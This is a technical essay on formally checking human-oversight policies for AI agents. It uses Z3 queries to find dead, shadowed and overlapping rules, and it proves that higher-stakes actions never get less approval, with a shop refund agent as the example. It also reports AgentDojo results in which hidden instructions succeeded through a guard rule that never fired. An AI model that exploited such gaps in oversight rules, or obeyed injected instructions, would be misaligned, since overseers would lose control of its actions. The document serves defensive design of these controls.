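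A core can also omit rules that matter for the repair. The core for rule 6 omits rule 4 because rules 3 and 5 would cover the range without it. But rule 4 comes before rule 5, and it decides VIP refunds of $1,001 to $5,000. The query `possible(fires[3], guards[5])` checks whether rule 4 decides any action that rule 6 matches. It does. For example, a $1,500 refund to a VIP whose account is flagged runs immediately, without a log entry. Running the same query for every earlier rule finds all the rules that prevent rule 6 from deciding actions it matches.

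How much a shadowed rule matters depends on its level. If it is stricter than the rules before it, a safeguard is missing. If it is more lenient, people are approving actions that somebody meant to run without approval, which wastes time and may teach them to approve without looking. If the level is the same, the rule is redundant. The query `solve(domain, guards[6], level < 3)` checks rule 7 for the serious case, a missing safeguard, by searching for an action that matches the rule but gets less oversight than it requires, as any refund above $10,000 does.

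### Redundant rules and the default

Rule 9 is live but redundant. It assigns level 2 to every irreversible deletion, but without it those deletions would reach the default, which is also level 2.

Rule 9 is worth keeping in case the default changes. Suppose the shop connects a dozen harmless tools, gets tired of approving their calls and lowers the default to level 1. If rule 9 had been removed, irreversible deletions would then start to run without a person's approval, even though the edit to the default didn't mention them. A redundant rule can also record a decision that would otherwise be implicit.

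Whether a rule is redundant depends on the other rules. The loop doesn't report rule 5 as redundant, even though the default would give level 2 to almost everything that rule 5 decides. Without rule 5, rule 7 would take effect, and refunds above $10,000 would need two approvals instead of one. If a policy contains the same rule twice, deleting either copy changes no outcome, but deleting both changes the policy. The check therefore has to run again after each deletion, because rules that are redundant individually may not all be removable together.

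The default needs a query of its own:

```python
complete = And(action != other,
               Implies(action == refund, has_amount),
               Implies(action == delete, has_reversible))

solve(domain, fires_default)              # finds an action
solve(domain, complete, fires_default)    # no solution
```

The first query can return a tool that the policy doesn't list, a refund without an amount, or a deletion that isn't marked as reversible or irreversible. The default rule is dead only if none of these can occur. A dead default doesn't need fixing, since it does no harm and will apply if one of the assumptions turns out to be false.

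Some engines allow a policy without a default. pkg.go.dev's *CEL Policy* (2025) documents a first-match rule format for the Common Expression Language, in which a last rule without a condition serves as the default. If every rule has a condition, the compiler gives the policy an optional result, which may be empty. It does this even when the conditions together cover every case, because it only checks whether each rule has a condition. A solver can determine whether the empty result can occur.

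### Overlapping rules with different outcomes

In the example policy, eight of the 36 pairs of rules overlap, and six of those eight assign different levels. Two rules overlap if the earlier one can decide an action that also matches the later one, which `possible(fires[i], guards[j])` checks for each pair.

| Rules | Actions that the earlier rule decides and the later one also matches | Actual level | Level in the later rule |
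|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | refunds up to $100 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | VIP refunds of $101 to $1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 6 | refunds of $500 to $1,000 on flagged accounts | 1 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 | VIP refunds of $1,001 to $5,000 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 and 6 | VIP refunds of $1,001 to $2,000 on flagged accounts | 0 | 2 |
| 5 and 7 | refunds above $10,000 | 2 | 3 |

Most first-match policies rely on such overlaps. Rule 2 is a deliberate exception to rule 3, and rule 4 was presumably meant as an exception to rule 5. But rule 4 also overlaps with rule 6, and VIP status currently outweighs a suspicion of fraud only because rule 4 comes first. The people who wrote the policy may never have discussed whether it should.

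A solver can't distinguish a deliberate exception from an accidental overlap, so somebody has to read this list. Under first-match evaluation, a pair is more worrying when the earlier rule is more lenient, but keeping only those pairs removes just one row here. In a long policy, it helps to record which overlaps someone has reviewed and report only new ones.

### Shadowing in Cedar, where rules have no order

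No statement in Cedar can come too late, so the term "shadowed" has a different meaning there. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source toolkit that consists of the translator from Cedar to formulas and a command-line program built on it. The program looks for four faults in a set of policies:

- a shadowed permit, which has no effect because another permit already allows all its requests;
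- an impossible condition, which stops a permit from ever allowing anything;
- a forbid override, in which a forbid statement denies everything that a permit allows;
- a complete denial, in which the policies refuse every request for some combination of user type, action and resource type.

A shadowed permit in Cedar corresponds to a redundant rule in the worked policy. It still matches requests and would allow them if the permit that shadows it were removed. When two permits are equivalent, each shadows the other, and only one of them can safely be removed. A forbid override is closer to what happened to rule 7, because the permit's requests get a different outcome from the one its author specified.

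The definition of a shadowed permit compares a permit with only one other, so it has the same gap that hides rule 6. If one permit allows refunds up to $1,000 and a second allows refunds above $1,000, a third that allows refunds from $500 to $2,000 has no effect, but neither of the others covers it alone. The underlying analyses can close this gap. Torlak's check tests whether one set of policies allows everything another set allows, so it can compare the third permit with the first two together. AWS presents the command-line program as a reference implementation with a few useful checks and encourages developers to build more.

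An example in the announcement shows a fault that a search for dead rules would miss. A photo-sharing application has one long policy that lets people view and comment on their own photos and other people's public image files. To make it easier to read, a developer splits it into a permit for owners, a permit for image files and a forbid statement for private files. The program reports that the new version is less permissive than the old one, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. All three new statements have an effect, and the fault is in the overlap between the owners' permit and the forbid statement. AWS repairs it by removing the forbid statement and adding "unless the file is private" to the permit for image files, after which the program proves the two versions equivalent.

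Torlak timed such queries by running a demonstration tool, built on SymCert, on all eight example applications that Cedar's developers publish. For each combination of user type, action and resource type, the tool checked whether any policy always allows or always denies, whether one policy implies another and whether two are equivalent.

| Application | Policies | Queries | Median solving time (ms) | Findings |
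|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocumentCloud | 15 | 448 | 0 | 2 |
| GitHub | 9 | 224 | 0 | 0 |
| HotelChains | 6 | 198 | 23 | 0 |
| SalesOrgs | 10 | 318 | 0 | 2 |
| StreamingService | 6 | 117 | 0 | 0 |
| TagsNRoles | 2 | 20 | 37 | 0 |
| TaxPreparer | 2 | 7 | 25 | 0 |
| TinyTodo | 7 | 195 | 24 | 2 |

The 1,527 queries took about 23 seconds on a quad-core desktop or laptop processor. In three of the applications the tool found shadowing and redundancy, which Torlak describes as unintended. The language's developers wrote these applications to show how to use it, so ordinary policies are unlikely to have fewer of these faults. The applications are small, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rules. Even so, checking the 3,160 pairs among eighty rules would take about two minutes at 40 milliseconds each, if the formulas stayed as simple as these.

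AWS has built similar checks into AgentCore, its platform for building and running agents. Users can describe a rule in plain English and get a draft in Cedar. According to AWS, automated reasoning then flags drafts that are too permissive or too restrictive, or that contain conditions that can never hold. For rules submitted directly, AWS's *Policy create and update* describes two modes. `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS` analyses the new policy together with all existing ones and rejects it if it is overly permissive, overly restrictive or ineffective. `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` only checks the policy against the declared tools and their fields, so it rejects a rule for a tool that doesn't exist. But it would presumably accept, without a warning, a permit that requires an amount both below 100 and above 500, because that condition uses only real fields.

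The strict mode could be awkward for authors who add redundant statements on purpose. One of AWS's example statements forbids refunds above 1,000. If no permit allows such refunds, the statement has no effect now, but it protects the organisation against a careless permit added later. If the analysis counts the statement as ineffective, the author has to add it in the mode that switches off every check of this kind.

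### Rules that fail because of the tools

A rule can also be inoperable because it doesn't fit the agent's tools, for example when it reads an argument that its tool lacks. Yu and colleagues measured how often a language model writes such rules when working from a policy document. Their system, NOMOS, has rules that block a call while a condition holds and rules that block a call until a condition holds. A program checks each rule, without a solver, against the tools' definitions and two tables. One lists the arguments each condition reads, and the other lists the tools that can make the condition true.

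In the retail policy of a benchmark for customer-service agents, the sentence about authenticating the user became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in. These included the two lookup tools that perform the login, so no conversation could proceed. The program repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. In the airline policy, the model wrote rules that required a login, although the airline had no login tool.

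To see what the checks contribute, Yu and colleagues processed the same 69 proposed airline rules and 46 proposed retail rules, many of them duplicates, with and without the checks.

| | Airline: rules | Airline: inoperable | Retail: rules | Retail: inoperable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All checks on | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All checks off | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The zeros are nearly guaranteed, since the grading looks for much the same faults that the checks remove. The second row is more informative, because it shows that most of the rules this model wrote would have failed if they had been put into force without first being checked. A larger model did better, but six of its 91 proposed airline rules read an argument that the tool lacks, and another would have permanently blocked all 14 airline tools. The sample is only two policies, but Yu and colleagues know of no reported rates of such defects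 for any other system.

A solver can find these mismatches too if the translation includes the tools' definitions. In the worked example, `Implies(action == delete, Not(has_amount))` states that deletions have no amount. With this constraint in the domain, a guard for deletions above a certain amount is contradictory. Without it, the solver assigns an amount to a deletion and reports the rule as live. NOMOS treats each condition as a name and doesn't analyze its contents, so it could not detect that "at most $1,000" and "more than $1,000" together leave no cases for rule 6. It also checks for lockouts one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool the other requires first.

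Repairing a dead rule can stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. Yu and colleagues also tested their rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. In a workplace chat application, one rule was supposed to stop the agent from writing to recipients the user had not named. It checked an argument called `recipient`, which the tools for channel messages and memberships do not have, so for those tools the condition was always false and the rule never blocked anything. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 trials, every time through a tool that this rule was supposed to guard. The repair replaced the condition with a broader one that checks any argument naming a target, and successful attacks fell to zero. With no attack present, the agent completed 90.5% of ordinary tasks without any rules, 57.1% with the original rules and 14.3% after the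 repair. The repaired rule blocks much of the chat application's legitimate work, which involves channels, people and links that the agent finds by reading. The original result understated how much the intended policy would limit the agent, because one of its rules was not working.

Replaying recorded tool calls can reveal whether a rule would block calls the agent should make, before the rule goes live. For a telecom company, NOMOS turned an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The rule passed every structural check. In recordings of an agent running without any rules, it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful conversations.

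### Conflicting rules for robots

Researchers who write rules for robots use a stricter notion of conflict. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) describes a language for such rules and applies it to a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people dress. Each rule requires or forbids an action after some event, often within a time limit. A rule can contain its own exceptions, but no rule takes precedence over another, so the robot has to obey all of them. Two rules conflict if a situation can arise in which the robot cannot obey both.

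One of the drone's rules requires it to fly home within a minute when its battery is critically low and the air is below 25 degrees. Another forbids it to fly home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. A model checker, a program that explores the possible sequences of events in a system, found a case where the two conflict. The battery runs low at 20 degrees, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and after another 47 seconds the drone is both required to fly home and forbidden to. First-match evaluation would have applied one rule, and the drone would have broken the other without anyone noticing. An organisation that sees its oversight rules as obligations that must all hold should treat any overlap between rules with different outcomes as an error until someone has approved it.

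Yaman and colleagues' treatment of redundancy is closer to that in agent policies. One rule requires the drone to sound an alarm when it starts filming near a person, and a second requires the alarm within two seconds, so the first is redundant. They note that redundant rules may help people understand what the rules imply, but want the tool to flag them because the verification doesn't need them. They compare rules in pairs to keep the model checker's work manageable, and expect a robot to have tens of rules at most. As with rule 6, pairwise comparison can miss a conflict that takes three rules to produce.

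Later work on the same language replaced the model checker with satisfiability checking. *Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First-Order Logic with Relational Objects* (2024) lists four faults this can find: redundant rules, conflicts that arise in particular situations, rules that nobody can trigger without a breach, and sets of rules so restrictive that the robot can't do its job. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) goes beyond reporting an unsatisfiable core and traces the solver's proof back to individual phrases in the rules. In one example, a rule is redundant because its required response follows from that of another rule with the same trigger. The tool highlights the trigger and the response but not an extra condition in the rule, because the redundancy doesn't depend on it.

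Shorter explanations seem to help. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) reports a trial of two versions of one such tool. The older version listed 15 sensor readings for one conflict, of which participants used three, and 21 for another, of which they used one. The newer version listed three for each, and participants needed about 40% less time on average to deal with a conflict. The trial had only four participants, so this is weak evidence at best.

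### Repairing the policy

The policy's maintainers can move a dead rule, narrow the rules that keep it from taking effect, or delete it. The right choice depends on why someone wrote the rule, which the solver can't determine. Deleting a dead rule never changes an outcome, but deleting rule 7 would remove the only sign that somebody once wanted two people to approve large refunds.

If the shop still wants that, the simplest repair is to move rule 7 above rule 5. The loop should then run again for every rule, since a rule that moves up takes actions from those it passes. A further query confirms that nothing else has changed:

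```python
fixed = rules[:4] + [rules[6]] + rules[4:6] + rules[7:]
new_level = first_match(fixed, default)
solve(domain, new_level != level, Not(And(pay, amount > 10000)))
```

The solver finds no solution, so only refunds above $10,000 have a new level. The loop now reports rule 5 as redundant, because the default would send refunds of $1,001 to $10,000 to one person anyway. The shop can keep rule 5 for the same reason it can keep rule 9.

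Narrowing rule 5 to refunds of at most $10,000 has the same effect, and the order of the two rules no longer matters. In Cedar, one narrows rules instead of reordering them. Narrowing can, however, leave a gap between the two guards. If someone writes `amount < 10000` in rule 5 and leaves `amount > 10000` in rule 7, a refund of exactly $10,000 matches neither rule and reaches the default. That is harmless here, but it would not be if the default let actions run. After narrowing a rule, one should therefore check again which actions reach the default.

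Rule 6 is harder to place. If it goes directly above rule 5, it is no longer dead, because it decides refunds of $1,001 to $2,000 on flagged accounts that don't belong to VIPs. But rule 5 would have given those refunds the same level, so rule 6 is redundant, and a check only for dead rules would miss this. To have its full effect, rule 6 must come before rules 3 and 4. All the rules are then live, but a flagged VIP's refund of $2,000 waits for a person while one of $2,001 runs immediately. None of the four queries can detect this, because each checks one action at a time.

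## Proving that higher stakes never receive less oversight

A flagged VIP's refund of $2,000 that waits for a person, while one of $2,001 runs immediately, breaks a principle most people would take for granted: an action with more at stake should not get less oversight. Escalation monotonicity is a descriptive name for this property, not an established term. To state it exactly, one needs a stakes order, a declared relation *x* ≼ *y* that holds when action *y* is at least as consequential as action *x*. A policy has the property if, for all possible actions *x* and *y*,

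> *x* ≼ *y* implies level(*x*) ≤ level(*y*)

The oversight level may stay the same as the stakes rise, but it may not fall. In the shop, the simplest order compares two refunds that differ only in amount and ranks the larger one as higher stakes.

### Where the demand comes from

The EU AI Act already makes a version of this principle law for high-risk AI systems. *Article 14* requires human oversight of them to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This requirement applies to whole systems rather than single actions, and a shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act. Still, an organisation would struggle to defend its oversight as commensurate if riskier actions got less of it.

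*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) applies the idea to individual actions. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the body that standardises internet protocols, and has no formal standing. It states that assurance should scale with risk and that a system should settle the required level before an action proceeds. The levels for agents' actions run from autonomous execution, through a proposed action that a person confirms, to a block that lasts until a person authorises the action. But the draft lets each deployment choose how to measure risk and convert it into a level, so a system could record its decisions exactly as the draft describes and still give larger refunds less oversight.

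### Why one query needs two actions

A query must compare two actions to express a violation of monotonicity. In the original policy, an $800 refund to a VIP gets level 1, which is reasonable on its own, and a $3,000 refund to the same VIP gets level 0, as rule 4 is meant to ensure. Together, these results violate monotonicity because the larger refund gets less oversight.

Itzhaky, Shoham and Vizel (2023), in *Hyperproperty Verification as CHC Satisfiability*, treat monotonicity as a 2-safety property, which relates two runs of the same program. Their example program adds up the squares of the whole numbers in an interval, and a larger interval should give a larger total. The usual method combines the program with a copy of itself and checks both together. This is difficult with loops because the proof depends on how the two copies advance. If they advance in step, the copy with the larger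 interval starts with smaller numbers, so its total falls behind before it overtakes the other. The proof becomes much simpler if the copy with the smaller interval is paused until the other reaches the start of that interval.

An autonomy policy of the kind considered here has no loops. The variable `level` holds one if-then-else expression, so it is enough to write that expression twice with separate variables:

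```python
fields = [action, amount, vip, flagged, reversible,
          has_amount, has_reversible]

def at(term, tag):
    return substitute(term, *[(v, Const(f"{v}_{tag}", v.sort()))
                              for v in fields])

def x(term): return at(term, "x")
def y(term): return at(term, "y")

def find_drop(level, order):
    solve(x(domain), y(domain), order, y(level) < x(level))

by_amount = And([x(v) == y(v) for v in fields if v is not amount]
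                + [x(amount) <= y(amount)])

find_drop(level, by_amount)      # finds a pair
```

The function `x` renames every field in a formula, so `x(amount)` is the first action's amount and `x(level)` is its oversight level. The function `y` does the same for the second action. The order `by_amount` holds when the two actions agree in every field except the amount, and the second action's amount is at least as large as the first's. The last constraint requires less oversight on the second action, which is the negation of the property.

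Z3 returns a VIP customer with a first amount between $101 and $1,000 and a second between $1,001 and $5,000. The numbers it picks can be unhelpful, such as 437 and 2,906. Because amounts are whole dollars, a variant of the query can find the exact place where the level falls:

```python
solve(domain, pay, substitute(level, (amount, amount + 1)) < level)
```

This check compares each refund with one that is a dollar larger. The larger refund gets less oversight in only one case, when a VIP refund rises from $1,000, the upper limit of rule 3, to $1,001, the first amount that rule 4 decides.

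### Repairing the refund rules

Since rule 3 takes VIP refunds that rule 4 would have let through, the obvious repair is to move rule 4 above rule 3:

```python
moved = rules[:2] + [rules[3], rules[2]] + rules[4:]
find_drop(first_match(moved, default), by_amount)      # no solution

top6 = [moved[5]] + moved[:5] + moved[6:]
find_drop(first_match(top6, default), by_amount)       # finds a pair
```

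The first check now passes because VIP refunds run immediately up to $5,000 and need one approval above that. But rule 7 is still dead, so a $50,000 refund still needs only one approval. The property only compares oversight levels with one another, so it can hold even when the level for the largest refunds is too low.

If the shop then revives rule 6 by moving it to the top of the list, the second check finds that a flagged VIP's refund of $1,500 gets level 2, but one of $3,000 gets level 0 from rule 4 because it exceeds rule 6's upper limit of $2,000. That limit was harmless as long as a stricter rule applied to refunds above it.

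A list of refund rules that avoids all these faults starts with the largest amounts and removes that upper limit:

```python
repaired = [
    (action == read, 0),
    (And(pay, amount > 10000), 3),
    (And(pay, flagged, amount >= 500), 2),
    (And(pay, vip, amount <= 5000), 0),
    (And(pay, amount <= 100), 0),
    (And(pay, amount <= 1000), 1),
    (action == refund, 2),                 # the remaining refunds
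    (And(wipe, reversible), 1),
    (And(wipe, Not(reversible)), 2),
]
new_level = first_match(repaired, default)
find_drop(new_level, by_amount)            # no solution
```

The flagged VIP's refunds get these levels under the four versions:

| Refund | Original | Rule 4 above rule 3 | Rule 6 also moved to the top | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $800 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
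| $1,500 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $8,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $50,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

As the first row shows, moving rule 4 up removes the log entry for the $300 refund. A repair can always remove a drop by either raising the level of the higher-stakes action or lowering that of the other, and this one lowers the other. The query `solve(domain, new_level < level)` searches for actions that lose oversight, and the only ones are VIP refunds of $101 to $1,000 (up to $499 if the account is flagged). If the shop wants to keep those log entries, it can instead leave rule 4 where it was and raise its level to 1. VIP refunds would then get levels 0, 1, 1 and 2 as the amount rises. This also passes, so the solver can't determine which repair the shop should use.

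A policy that adapts to an agent's record can lose this property again while it is running. Zagarella's draft describes a scheme in which one failed check immediately raises the requirement for the affected class of actions by a level, and only a sustained run of successes lowers it. Suppose the shop treats refunds up to $1,000 as one class. After two failures in that class, an ordinary customer's $800 refund needs two approvals, while a $3,000 refund still needs one. Relaxing requirements can have the same effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends using an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when people can stop approving its actions. That record is likely to be most complete at the higher levels, where people already check every action. If the shop relaxes only those levels, $3,000 refunds could run immediately while $800 refunds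 still leave a log entry. The shop can prevent both cases by raising every higher-stakes class at least as far as the one that failed, and by never lowering a class's requirement below that of a lower-stakes class.

### Choosing a stakes order

So far the order has compared only refunds that differ in amount. A broader order can expose more faults, but it requires more decisions from the organisation. The Singapore Consensus recommends that human decisions depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, which are candidate fields for a broader order.

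The most ambitious choice is to give every action a single score, which makes any two actions comparable. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define the risk of an AI system as expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Such a score is hard to obtain. Their own system cannot observe expected harm directly, so it uses estimates of risk in the system's data, hardware and models.

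A single score also imposes a stricter requirement than it may seem to. If two actions have the same score, each has at least the stakes of the other, so their levels must be equal. The oversight level can then depend on nothing but the score. If the shop uses the amount as the score, its VIP exception becomes a violation:

```python
by_score = And(x(pay), y(pay), x(amount) <= y(amount))
find_drop(new_level, by_score)             # finds a pair
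```

One such pair is an ordinary customer's $200 refund at level 1 and a VIP's $3,000 refund at level 0. If the shop believes that only the money matters, it should accept this result and remove the VIP exception. It could also weight the score, for example by counting each dollar refunded to an ordinary customer as 50 dollars refunded to a VIP. That weighting fits the immediate-refund thresholds of $100 and $5,000. But a VIP's $5,001 refund gets level 2, while an ordinary customer's $500 refund, which now has a higher score, gets only level 1. To pass the check, the shop would have to keep the same ratio between its ordinary and VIP thresholds at every level.

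A field-by-field order asks for less. It counts one action as having at least the stakes of another only if none of the fields points the other way:

```python
by_fields = And(
    x(action) == y(action),
    x(has_amount) == y(has_amount),
    x(has_reversible) == y(has_reversible),
    x(amount) <= y(amount),
    Implies(x(flagged), y(flagged)),        # a flag raises the stakes
    Implies(y(vip), x(vip)),                # VIP status lowers them
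    Implies(y(reversible), x(reversible)))  # and so does reversibility
find_drop(new_level, by_fields)             # no solution
```

The levels of the repaired policy show why it passes. They never fall from top to bottom, and at every amount a flag or the loss of VIP status leaves the level the same or raises it:

| Refund | VIP | Ordinary | Flagged VIP | Flagged ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
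| up to $100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $101 to $499 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $500 to $1,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $1,001 to $5,000 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $5,001 to $10,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| above $10,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The price of this order is that it doesn't compare unlike actions. The ordinary customer's $200 refund has the lower amount but lacks VIP status, so neither it nor the VIP's $3,000 refund ranks above the other. Refunds and deletions are also unrelated, and a policy could let every irreversible deletion run at once without failing the check. An organisation can add the comparisons it is sure about. For example, this order also counts an irreversible deletion as at least as consequential as any refund up to $10,000:

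```python
across = Or(by_fields,
            And(x(pay), x(amount) <= 10000,
                y(wipe), Not(y(reversible))))
find_drop(new_level, across)                # no solution
```

Without the $10,000 limit, the check would fail, because a $50,000 refund gets level 3 and an irreversible deletion gets only level 2. The shop would then have to decide whether two people should approve such deletions too.

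The ordering must also account for missing fields. `by_fields` compares two refunds only if both have an amount or both lack one. But if the payment tool refunds the whole purchase when the amount is missing, such a refund could be as large as any other, so it should rank highest. The repaired policy fails under that ordering because a $20,000 refund needs two approvals, while a refund without an amount needs only one. Adding a first rule that assigns level 3 to refunds without an amount fixes this.

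People may disagree about how to order actions by risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions of AI agents by risk and reached only moderate agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This is a reason to compare actions field by field, since people who disagree about whether a $900 refund is risky can still agree that it is no less risky than a $400 refund to the same customer.

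The organisation should declare its order of stakes, whichever it chooses, before looking at the policy's results, because any policy passes if the stakes of an action are defined by the level the policy gives it. The line on VIP status in `by_fields` comes close to defining stakes this way. It is a claim about risk if the shop believes that VIPs rarely commit fraud. But if the shop only wants to please its best customers, the line is a commercial exception presented as a judgment about stakes, and it would be more honest to require equal VIP status and list the exception separately.

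### Checking one field at a time

When several fields can change at once, a counterexample may differ in all of them, so it's hard to see which change lowered the oversight level. A separate check for each field, with the others held fixed, avoids this problem. If every check passes, the policy is normally monotone in the combined order too. For example, an ordinary customer's refund might change from $300 and unflagged to $800 and flagged. This is the same as raising the amount first and then adding the flag. If the checks pass, neither step lowers the oversight level, so the combined change can't lower it either.

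This argument needs the action in the middle to be possible. A domain assumption that links fields can rule it out, though one that involves a single field, such as `amount >= 0`, cannot, because every value in the middle action comes from one of the two actions being compared. Suppose the shop's fraud system flags an account exactly when a refund exceeds $1,000, and someone adds `flagged == (amount > 1000)` to the domain. The check on amounts now passes for the original policy, because it holds the flag fixed and so compares VIP refunds only with others on the same side of $1,000. The check on the flag also passes, because no amount can occur both with and without the flag. But a VIP's $800 refund still gets level 1 and a $3,000 refund level 0. The combined order `by_fields` finds this pair because it lets both fields rise together.

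The query that raised the amount by one dollar also depends on which refunds are possible. It requires only the smaller refund to be in the domain. If refunds were possible only in multiples of $5, the query would still return the VIP refund of $1,000, even though the $1,001 refund it is compared with could not occur. Requiring both refunds to be in the domain would leave no pairs to compare, so the query would report no solution even though a $1,005 VIP refund gets less oversight than a $1,000 one.

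A different definition avoids these gaps by letting the other fields vary. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) defines a model as strongly group monotone for a chosen set of features if its output never falls when none of those features falls, however the remaining features change. For the shop, with the amount as the only chosen feature, this is the single-score order, which the VIP exception violates. Calling a policy "monotone" therefore doesn't specify whether it may treat two kinds of customer differently.

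For a policy with a few dozen rules, splitting the check mainly helps people read the results. For larger models it can also save time. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) checks that a model of sideways ground movement in earthquakes never predicts a lower risk when the shaking is stronger. The direct query, with two copies of the model, took 480 seconds. The model adds up the outputs of 100 decision trees, and a sum can't fall if none of its parts falls, so it was enough to check each tree separately.

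### Blocked actions and urgent ones

Because "blocked" counts as level 4, monotonicity requires a policy that blocks an action to also block every action with higher stakes. That is right for blocks based on risk. It would be wrong to block a $3,000 refund as too dangerous but let one person approve an $8,000 refund. But some blocks have nothing to do with risk. If the shop blocks refunds below $5 because the transaction fee exceeds the refund, the check reports that a $3 refund gets level 4 and a $50 refund gets level 0. Leaving blocked actions out of the comparison would remove this false alarm, but it would also hide the fault with the $3,000 refund. It is better to keep "blocked" as the highest level and exempt the fee rule by name.

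Other systems rank their outcomes differently. The strictest level in Zagarella's draft is a block that a person can lift, which corresponds to level 2 or 3 in the shop. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) uses two scales. When several policies apply to the same event, "deny" outranks "quarantine", but in the part of the system that carries out decisions, quarantining the agent is the highest of five levels. Anyone checking monotonicity in such a system has to decide first which scale measures oversight.

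A more serious difficulty is that more oversight could do more harm when a protective action is urgent. Suppose the shop's agent can also freeze an account from which a thief is ordering goods. Freezing an account affects a customer more than a $50 refund does, so the stakes order may require a person's approval. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as suspending the agent until the approver responds. At three in the morning a response could take hours, and the thief would keep ordering in the meantime.

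The property can stay unchanged if the stakes order accounts for the harm caused by delay. One way is to split the action in two. A 24-hour freeze is easy to undo, so it can rank low and run with a log entry, while a permanent closure ranks high and waits for approval. Pathak and Jain's system has a similar asymmetry. It isolates an agent automatically when violations accumulate, with a median delay of 127 milliseconds between an operation and the enforcement action, but only an operator can reset its emergency cut-off once it has triggered. Another way is to leave protective actions out of the comparison and give them their own rules. That exemption should name specific tools, because people would be tempted to put inconvenient cases into a general category of "protective" actions.

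### Minimum-oversight rules

A policy that lets every action run at once is monotone, since no action gets less oversight than another. So is one that sends everything to two people. A proof of monotonicity therefore has to come with requirements on the levels themselves. A minimum-oversight rule states that every action of some kind gets at least a given level. It concerns one action at a time, so an ordinary query can check it:

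```python
minimums = [
    ("refund above $10,000",  And(pay, amount > 10000), 3),
    ("flagged, $500 or more", And(pay, flagged, amount >= 500), 2),
    ("irreversible deletion", And(wipe, Not(reversible)), 2),
    ("unlisted tool",         action == other, 2),
]
for name, condition, least in minimums:
    if possible(condition, new_level < least):
        print(name, "can get too little oversight")
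```

The repaired policy passes all four. The original policy, and the version with rule 4 above rule 3, fail the first two.

Proving monotonicity makes minimums easier to check. In the order `by_fields`, the lowest-stakes refund above $10,000 is one of $10,001 to an unflagged VIP. Once the solver has proved monotonicity, testing that one refund is enough to show that every refund above $10,000 needs two approvals. Monotonicity also covers actions that nobody thought to write a minimum for.

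Besides its general principle, Article 14 sets a minimum level of oversight for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on an identification until "at least two natural persons" have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A formula for this rule must include the exception, which lowers the guaranteed minimum in those fields.

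*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scheme that one could also write as minimums. Low-risk reads run with a log entry, while external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments need renewed approval. Even the repaired policy is too lenient by this standard, because it doesn't log reads and it allows refunds up to $100 and reversible deletions without approval.

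Minimum levels still allow a policy in which every action waits for two people. Zagarella justifies rapid tightening on the grounds that temporary extra assurance is a small burden compared with a missed safety event. *Oversight Has a Capacity* challenges the assumption that more escalation is safer. Each request uses up some of the reviewers' attention and makes them more likely to approve without looking, and in the paper's experiments safety was highest when only some actions went to a person. An organisation can limit unnecessary requests by setting maximum levels for harmless actions, such as level 1 for all reads, and checking them using the same loop with the inequality reversed. The formulas can't give the total number of requests, because they don't include how often each action occurs.

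### A verified risk evaluator

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) report a complete set of such proofs for a related kind of rule system, a program that assesses the security of AI projects. An assessor scores each of a project's security controls, such as limiting the rate of requests or scanning code for vulnerabilities, from 0 to 3. The program uses these scores to compute the feasibility of each known technique for attacking AI systems, also from 0 to 3. Strengthening a control must never make an attack more feasible, which has the same form as escalation monotonicity but with the output falling instead of rising.

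Huang and colleagues had an SMT solver search for cases where raising some control scores, without lowering any, made an attack more feasible. Their evaluation covered 54 attack techniques and 15 controls, each with four possible scores. This allows about a billion combinations of scores and 10¹⁵ comparable pairs, far too many to test individually. The solver found no such case for any of the 54 techniques. It also found no violations in 248 further queries, which checked that all values stay within the scale, that every input gets a result, and that the program applies its rules in the declared order of priority.

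The monotonicity result covers many pairs, but it is to be expected because the program generates its rules from a monotone template. The template distinguishes core protections from optional ones and simplifies to one expression, in which the feasibility is the largest of 0, 3 minus the strength of the weakest core protection, and 2 minus the strength of the weakest optional one. The strength of each protection is a combination of minimums and maximums of the control scores. Raising a score can't lower a minimum or a maximum, so the template is monotone whatever the controls are. The solver's result is still useful because it shows that the generated rules behave as the template specifies.

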